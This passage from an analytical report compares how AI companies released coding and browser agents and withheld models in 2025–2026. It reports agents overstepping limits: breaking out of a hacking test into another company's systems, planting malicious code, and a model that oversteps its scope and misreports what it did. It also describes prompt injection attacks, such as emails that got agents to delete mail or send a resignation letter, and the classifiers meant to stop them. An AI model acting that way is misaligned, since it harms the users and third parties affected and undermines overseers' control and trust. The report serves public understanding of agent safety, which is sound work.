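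In March 2026 Anthropic went further with "auto mode", in which software approves most actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier checks each action beforehand for signs of danger, such as deleting many files, sending out sensitive data or running malicious code. The action goes ahead if the classifier finds none. If the classifier blocks it, Claude has to try another approach, and if Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, auto mode eventually prompts the user.

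Anthropic described auto mode as a middle path between Claude Code's default settings, which asked about every edit and command, and turning off the checks altogether. Some developers had turned them off because the defaults didn't let them start a large task and walk away. Auto mode is an improvement for those developers. For developers who used to read every request, it replaces their own review with a classifier that Anthropic admits can fail, for example when it doesn't know enough about the user's systems to recognize a risk. Whether auto mode made Claude Code safer overall therefore depends on which of these groups adopted it and how carefully people had been reading the prompts.

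Anthropic still recommended an isolated environment for auto mode. It released the feature as a research preview, first to Team plan customers, and kept it off by default in the desktop app. In May 2026, auto mode was still labeled a preview in Anthropic's documentation. Some actions still needed a person's approval. According to a companion page, no standing permission could approve deleting certain critical folders.

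### Whether the defaults grew more alike

The three terminal agents began with nearly the same rule, which let them read freely but required them to ask before editing or running anything. By 2026 OpenAI had moved furthest from that rule.

| Agent | Default in 2025 | Default in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Asks before edits, commands and fetching web pages | Asks before edits and commands |
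| Codex CLI | Asks before edits and commands | No network access, and can write only in the project folder |
| Codex in the cloud | Sealed container with no internet during tasks | The same, unless the user turns internet access on |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before edits and commands, with no sandbox | Asks before edits and commands |

OpenAI's documentation of the 2026 settings for Codex describes limits that the operating system enforces on the user's machine. In the cloud version, OpenAI now removes the passwords and keys needed for setup from the container before the agent starts work.

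The agents' options converged more than their default settings did. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, which had relied on approvals, and all three companies gave developers a way to turn the protections off. OpenAI's *Codex manual* calls its least restricted setting "danger-full-access", and Anthropic's equivalent warning is in the name of its `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. But by default in 2026, Claude Code still relied on asking the developer for approval, while Codex relied more on a sandbox.

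Google had largely left the comparison by then. On June 18, 2026, a week short of a year after the free offer began, it stopped serving Gemini CLI to personal accounts, including those of paying AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. Google directs these users to Antigravity, its newer family of coding agents, according to its *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Companies with a business license and developers who paid per use kept their access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

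### From code to the whole desktop

An agent that can edit files and run commands can also do many jobs unrelated to software, such as sorting receipts or turning a folder of notes into a report. In January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, which works like Claude Code but on documents and other everyday files. In March it let Claude control the user's own Mac desktop, in both Cowork and Claude Code. When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it had recommended a virtual machine kept away from sensitive data, but now Claude could operate the computer where people keep their files, email and passwords.

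OpenAI moved in the same direction. It released a Codex app for the Mac in February 2026 and later built Codex's abilities into ChatGPT, including ChatGPT Work. *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, contrasts Anthropic, which expanded from a successful coding agent to other kinds of work, with OpenAI, which brought its coding agent to ChatGPT's huge existing audience.

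Some of the pressure came from outside the three companies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps, became popular in early 2026. That February, its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was developing its coding agents into all-purpose assistants as the industry shifted toward such tools.

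As agents spread to desktops, they combined coding with computer use, along with the risks of both. A desktop agent may read any email a stranger sends, whereas a coding agent mostly reads a project the developer has chosen. Desktop users are also less likely than developers to be able to work out what an unfamiliar command does, so an accountant who wants help with receipts may have no better option than to approve it.

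### Revenue and users

Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $14 billion by February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that, or roughly 18%. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth.

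Huxiu reports that Claude Code's revenue rose from more than $6 billion a year at the end of March to $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. These look like outside estimates, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Anthropic's total revenue had risen to about $65 billion a year by the end of July, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Claude Code still brought in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and most of the rest came from customers who paid to use its models directly.

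Codex then began to catch up. In August 2026, the head of Codex announced that it had passed 20 million weekly users, twice the number OpenAI had reported in July. Earlier figures included ChatGPT Work users, and the new one may too, so it may be a poor measure of how many people write software with Codex. The tracking company TickerTrends estimated that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10, and Claude Code 5.2%. It was not yet clear how many of the new Codex users would become well-paying business customers.

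Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI, together receive 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding, and that one is far ahead of the other.

These sums gave all three companies a strong reason to release coding agents quickly, but they do not show that Anthropic succeeded because it was first. Claude Code launched only seven weeks before Codex CLI. Its fastest reported growth came between February and June 2026, when developers had been able to choose among all three agents for at least seven months. By then the quality of the models probably mattered more than who had launched first. If so, Anthropic could have delayed Claude Code by a couple of months in early 2025, to test it more or write a separate safety document for it, without losing much of the business it later won.

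## Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, from August 2025

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put an agent into the browser that a consumer uses every day. Most people's browsers are already logged in to their email, shops and work accounts. OpenAI's Operator had avoided those logins by using a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's browser that it later renamed Claude in Chrome, on August 26. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a whole browser with an agent built in, on October 21. Anthropic started with 1,000 people, while anyone with a Mac and a personal ChatGPT account could download Atlas.

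### Anthropic's pilot

Only subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan could join the waitlist. The plan cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

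Users chose which websites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. An experimental "autonomous mode" removed most of these requests. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated material, and advised users to keep Claude away from legal and medical information.

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension with 123 prompt injection cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. New safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%.

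Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. The safeguards reduced the success rate of those attacks from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, so a user who approved each action might have stopped some of the attacks. Willison still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. An attack that works on one in nine agents is worthwhile for the attacker, who can put one malicious instruction on a page that thousands of agents visit.

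The 11.2% rate was also lower than the rate for Anthropic's older computer-use tool. Anthropic was therefore limiting the new product to 1,000 people while any developer could still use the older tool, which did worse on the same kind of test.

### Atlas and its first week

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the browser was available worldwide on the Mac to users of the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Its agent was available in preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. Atlas was on by default for Business customers and off by default for larger Enterprise customers, and OpenAI advised both groups to evaluate it with low-risk data.

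OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, or opening other programs and files on the computer. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, add that the agent could not use saved passwords or autofill data. Anthropic had blocked Claude from banking sites, but OpenAI let the agent work on them under the same watch mode as Operator. Users could also run the agent in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts.

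The ban on saved passwords gave limited protection outside that mode. If the user was already logged in to a mailbox, a hijacked agent could read it without the password.

Outsiders found weaknesses in ChatGPT Atlas within two days of its launch, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*. One person built a web page with buttons that secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard when the agent clicked them. The user might later paste the link into the address bar and land on a fake login page. On October 28, a week after the launch, OpenAI gave the agent a separate clipboard. According to Tech Digest, researchers also showed that hidden instructions in a Google Docs file could affect Atlas.

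Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a post on prompt injection within hours of the launch. Its examples came from two other AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and Fellou, so they showed a problem with AI browsers in general. Willison complained that OpenAI's main defense seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times.

OpenAI warned in its launch post for Atlas that the safeguards would not stop every attack, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem". OpenAI also cited thousands of hours of attack testing. But the launch post gave no success rate for attacks on Atlas, although OpenAI had published such rates for Operator in January and customers could see one for Claude for Chrome.

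### What the 1.4% measured

In November 2025 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and published a new test of its extension. An attacking program tried and combined many techniques known to work, adapting as it went, with 100 attempts in each test environment. With no safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded. The safeguards from the August launch lowered this only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

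Most of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the new model. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fell from 10.7% with the August safeguards to 2.0% with the improved ones. The earlier safeguards had looked better in August, when they halved the success rate on Anthropic's original test cases.

The 1.4% is the share of individual attempts that worked, not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some environments are easier to attack than others and the successes cluster there.

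In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Google's and OpenAI's models did worse, with rates as high as 92%. The test was not specific to the Chrome extension, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 1.4%.

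Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. It cited the improvements in the same post as one reason for opening the extension to every Max subscriber.

### Stronger attacks in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in the original test, even without extra safeguards, so the company replaced the test with a harder one. Professional testers wrote the new attacks, and Anthropic kept the test environments out of its models' training. The table shows how the results changed between tests.

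| Published | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 123 cases from Anthropic | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive program | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Professional testers | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Professional testers | Opus 4.5, with 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |

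Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that one in six of the new attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, even with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 (last row). Part of the difference from November's 1.4% may come from other changes, such as a new grading method. But the safeguards that had justified the wider release hardly helped against skilled human attackers.

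The newer safeguards have two layers. Detectors called probes scan each page or email before Claude acts on it, and warn Claude if the text looks like an attack. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode then compares each action Claude proposes with the user's original request. If a user asks for draft replies and a malicious email gets Claude to try to forward the whole mailbox, the classifier can block the forwarding even if the probes missed the email. The classifier would probably have more trouble with an attack that stays within the request, such as a shop's page that steers Claude to an overpriced kettle when the user has asked it to buy a kettle.

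In July Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with both layers in place, in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2% given that result, so The Decoder's suggestion that the model might have solved prompt injection in the browser is too strong. In August, Anthropic reported a 0.3% attack success rate against another model, Claude Fable 5, and said all the successful attacks were of low severity.

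Control of the whole desktop was harder to protect. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts could beat Claude Opus 4.6's safeguards in 57.1% of cases when the model worked through a graphical interface. By July, Opus 5 with probes still failed in one of 14 desktop scenarios.

Anthropic's July document also gives results for OpenAI's models on a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in the comparison. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, and it covers models without the monitors that OpenAI puts around its products. The results suggest that Anthropic's model was more resistant to attack, but they don't show how much safer one company's browser agent was than the other's.

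### OpenAI's admission

On December 22, 2025, two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). It compared the problem to scams aimed at people and expected to work on it for years.

The same post describes an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses before criminals did. The attacker writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the instruction and tries again, several times, before settling on a final attack. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

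One attack it found was an email instructing the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like this and sent the update to all Atlas users. After the update, the agent spotted the resignation email and warned the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. But an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. One fixed example is much weaker evidence than a failure rate, even an imperfect one like Anthropic's.

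OpenAI told users to prefer logged-out mode, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever was needed. This advice reduces the risk but also rules out some tasks that make an agent in a logged-in browser attractive.

### Wider access, fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* list the date of each expansion in 2025, and Anthropic dates the general release to August 2026. OpenAI's main steps in 2026 were a Chrome extension for its coding agent (MacRumors, *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension*, 2026) and a new desktop app (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026).

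| Date | Company | Who gained access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 26, 2025 | Anthropic | 1,000 Max subscribers |
| September 16, 2025 | Anthropic | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| September 29, 2025 | Anthropic | All Max subscribers still on the waitlist |
| October 21, 2025 | OpenAI | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac, for the Atlas agent |
| November 24, 2025 | Anthropic | All Max subscribers, in beta |
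| December 18, 2025 | Anthropic | All paying subscribers, in beta |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Codex users, in their own Chrome browser |
| July 9, 2026 | OpenAI | Users on every plan, including Free, through a desktop app with its own browser |
| August 26, 2026 | Anthropic | All paying subscribers, as a regular product |

As more people used the agents, the agents could also do more without supervision. From September 2025, Claude could keep working while the user looked at another tab. From November, users could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again, or schedule recurring tasks. With the general release, Claude began to approve most of its own actions, subject to the classifier. It still asked before making purchases or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

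Also in August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude a separate browser inside its desktop app, on by default for most paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* explains that this browser has none of the user's logins unless the user brings them over site by site. Banking and email logins are not brought over unless the user deliberately includes them. This is safer than working in the user's own browser, but customers now make a choice about banking that Anthropic made for them in the pilot.

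OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after its launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, linked the closure to OpenAI's cuts to side projects. OpenAI continued to offer browser agents under other names. According to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the new desktop app could download files, which Atlas's agent could not do. That same month, OpenAI let ChatGPT's cloud browser stay signed in to users' accounts. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the browser asked by default before using a website, and the model did not see passwords typed into its sign-in form. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) pointed out that a lasting login makes prompt injection dangerous.

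### Why they went ahead

Both companies released their agents with prompt injection unsolved, treating it as a risk to reduce, like online fraud. Banks offer online accounts even though some customers fall for scams. The comparison is reasonable if losses are small and somebody covers them, but neither company promised in these announcements to compensate users whose agents gave away money or data.

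Anthropic had two further reasons. It thought browser agents were inevitable and noted that other companies were already releasing them, so its own research could help protect everyone. It also argued that internal tests cannot reproduce the variety of real browsing. Some evidence supports this second argument. Anthropic later wrote that it trained Claude on a growing library of attacks, some of them from monitoring real use. It had published no such link between its 2024 computer-use beta and later safeguards.

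Anthropic kept the pilot at 1,000 people for only three weeks. The release notes for both September expansions list new abilities but no new attack results. Anthropic had said it wanted the attack success rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it did not name a number, so outsiders could not check whether the extension had met the standard.

Competition is a likely reason for the pace. Perplexity already had an AI browser, Google was adding Gemini to Chrome, and OpenAI launched Atlas between two of Anthropic's expansions. This doesn't prove that Anthropic hurried, and its safeguards improved before the November expansion.

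### A cautious start under the same structure

The small pilot is better explained by the extension's audience, which, as with Google's Mariner, was consumers and not developers. Anthropic's legal structure can't explain it alone, because the company had the same structure in October 2024, when it gave every developer access to computer use. OpenAI also varied how widely it released agents while under nonprofit control. It limited Operator to US subscribers on its most expensive plan in January 2025, then offered the Atlas agent on much cheaper plans worldwide in October, after three months of experience with ChatGPT agent.

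In its announcements, Anthropic attributes the expansions to testing and better safeguards, and doesn't mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require a small trial, since its thresholds do not cover prompt injection. Managers seem to have made the decision without any governing body stepping in, though the company's mission may have influenced them.

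Anthropic's reputation for safety more plausibly influenced how it presented the release. A company that markets itself as careful has more to lose if its agent deletes someone's email, and more to gain from publishing its tests. Results of 0% are also good advertising, so they are weak evidence of candor. The 11.2% figure is better evidence, because Anthropic published it at launch, when it could only invite criticism. The 16.7% figure undercut Anthropic's earlier claim, although by then it also made the new safeguards look good.

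For ordinary customers, the difference in timing was small. Claude Pro subscribers got a browser agent on December 18, 2025, eight weeks after ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Claude's agent had the improved safeguards from November, which stopped most of the attacks Anthropic knew how to automate but few of those that professional testers later wrote.

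## Models withheld or delayed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public, and in September OpenAI shelved one about a month before its planned release. Between those months, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI restricted the hacking abilities of one of its own. All these models could carry out long tasks on their own, and the companies' agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, depend on models like them.

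### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed Anthropic's internal documents, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #162*. The documents included a draft announcement of a model larger and more expensive than Claude Opus. On April 7 Anthropic confirmed that it would not make the model generally available. It gave roughly 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity work only.

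Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start in using these skills to repair software before attackers could use them to break into it.

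Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. The company had concluded in its assessment under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low. Mowshowitz had already pointed out that hacking is not a major category in the policy's third version, although it is in OpenAI's and Google's equivalents. He called the policy a "trust me" document because Anthropic was doing what it considered responsible in ways the policy did not outline.

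Anthropic's overview of the decision mentions neither its board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust did not yet have the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic added that right to the policy three weeks later. On this evidence, managers held Mythos back at their own discretion and could have released it instead.

### Danger or cost

The leaked draft suggested another reason for the delay. Mythos was very expensive to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. The company was also short of computing power at peak hours, and that same week it made Claude subscribers use up their session limits faster during those hours. Mowshowitz thought the expense was plausibly interfering with the release, but added that Anthropic could have set a high price and seen who paid.

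Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, after up to $100 million in free credits for the program. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the first public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on June 9 at $10 and $50. The 60% price cut in two months is consistent with Anthropic waiting for a model that was cheaper to run, although prices are only a rough guide to costs.

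Danger explains Anthropic's restrictions on hacking better than cost does. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so they should cost about the same to run. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone but kept Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners, and cost cannot explain that difference. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 and $40 for a later version, less than a third of the original price, and customers still have to pass a vetting process. Cost may help explain why the public got no version of Mythos in April, but the safeguards weren't ready then either. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before Fable 5 came out.

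Anthropic had planned to test new safeguards on an Opus model first, because Opus posed less risk. Willison, who had called the failure rate of Anthropic's browser agent catastrophic, thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic had given similar reasoning for releasing computer use in October 2024, when it wanted to learn from a weaker model before the risks grew. That reasoning led it to release immediately in 2024 but to wait in 2026. The principle is easier to believe because following it sometimes loses the company sales.

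Anthropic kept using its best model internally during the nine weeks it withheld the model from public sale. Its staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, after a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, the first such review Anthropic had arranged before wide internal use. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic described heavy internal use for coding and other work by agents. The restriction protected outsiders from hackers using Mythos, but it did not address the risk examined in the assessment, that an agent might tamper with the systems of the company running it.

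On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

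### The forced withdrawal, June 12 to July 1

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals in any country, including its own foreign employees. The department used its powers over exports and cited national security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so customers could still use Claude Code with an older one.

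The letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If so, the Amazon report did not show anyone getting dangerous help that was unavailable elsewhere. The test is less useful for judging whether the same trick would have worked on harder targets. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, but the government had given it only verbal evidence to the contrary.

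The order came from very few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, and argued that this order did not meet that standard.

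On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a large allocation of computing power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

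Anthropic was complying with a legal order, so its board and the Trust had little to decide, and Anthropic mentioned neither body in its two statements. The episode is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's own restraint, but it does show how fast someone with the authority to stop a release can do so.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's caution that summer came after agents built on its models broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defenses, Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

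Astra, OpenAI's next model, was better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was not involved in the break-in. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

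OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In expert-run tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI held back some of its larger training runs until August 28. It had a written rule to follow, which Anthropic did not have when it restricted Mythos, but OpenAI both wrote the framework and judged when the safeguards were good enough.

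OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and released the rest of the model within days. The testers with full access included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing security program, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Like Anthropic's arrangement with Fable and Mythos, this gave ordinary customers a powerful model with restricted hacking abilities and gave vetted defenders more of those abilities.

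OpenAI monitored every use of tools by Astra for signs of unauthorized behavior, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". False alarms could interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user could review the flagged action and continue, but for developers who ran Astra through their own programs, the task stopped. Limiting the hacking abilities to trusted customers may have cost OpenAI less, because it was already seeking customers for defensive security work and saw those sales as a critical source of revenue.

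OpenAI also tested for a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where attacking the systems around the test was a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

That result did not hold in every setting. On September 28 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. By then, OpenAI had added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The extra weeks seem to have improved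 protection against a known failure more than against new ones, as with Operator's defenses against prompt injection.

OpenAI's announcements of September 1 and 3 mention neither its board nor the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which could have halted the release. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI, so it may well have discussed Astra in private. Paul Christiano was appointed to the committee six days after the release.

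### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the model as worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done.

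These faults matter most in an agent. For example, an agent asked to correct a sales report might lack permission to open one of the files. It might then find a password belonging to the user's colleague in an old message, log in as the colleague, and tell the user only that the report is fixed, so the user has no reason to look further.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. Customers would have given longer tasks to a model that was more likely to overstep and less likely to report it.

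The news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) questions the cynical view that OpenAI wanted publicity for a model supposedly too powerful to sell. It points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which OpenAI must have known. The reported faults were also unflattering, and a company looking for publicity would more likely choose a model's brilliance at hacking than its tendency to deceive.

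Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", and his account mentions no government order and no role for the board or the nonprofit. The Safety and Security Committee had the authority to make the decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which would include an agent that oversteps its limits. The committee's power to halt a release may have influenced managers even if the committee never used it, but there is no public evidence of such influence.

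It is unclear which rule GPT-6.1 failed. Jackson does not report whether it did badly on the alignment tests that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, which a model must pass before wide use inside the company. He credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should make it, because a rival might use the delay to get ahead.

OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it. It also kept releasing agents. On September 29 it added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the older model. Shelving the release therefore kept one unreliable model from customers but did not slow OpenAI's move toward agents that work unattended.

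### OpenAI sounds cautious, Anthropic loosens its safeguards

On September 1, the day OpenAI announced the limits on Astra, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* compared the two announcements. OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards might block legitimate work. Anthropic said its updated safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions.

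OpenAI said it was being especially careful because Astra was so much better at hacking, and that it expected to reduce the friction later. Anthropic said it was responding to complaints about cost, data storage and refusals of reasonable requests. It had required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could catch misuse. It now announced a way to monitor large customers' use without storing their data itself, much like a system OpenAI had recently previewed.

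Loosening the safeguards may have been reasonable, because Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added to end the June standoff blocked still more. If the new versions mostly stopped blocking those requests, the change helped customers a lot with little benefit to attackers. The percentages don't show whether this happened, because they measure how often the safeguards step in, not how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic reserved the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers.

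In August, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had more reason for caution because its agents had broken into another company, but Anthropic had reason too. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, and most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Only two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

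Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Anthropic was closer. It therefore had the more immediate reason to please its customers, while OpenAI needed to reassure governments after the break-in. Axios expected both to keep alternating between optimism and caution. A decision that costs a company sales is stronger evidence of restraint than the tone of one week's announcements. By the end of September each company had made such a decision, Anthropic by keeping Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

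## How the launches compare in timing, access and safeguards

Between October 2024 and June 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched three computer-use agents and four coding agents. Anthropic launched first in both categories, so the table counts days from its launch in each.

| Product | Date | Days after the first | Who had access | Where the agent ran | What needed approval | Safety document at launch |
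| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
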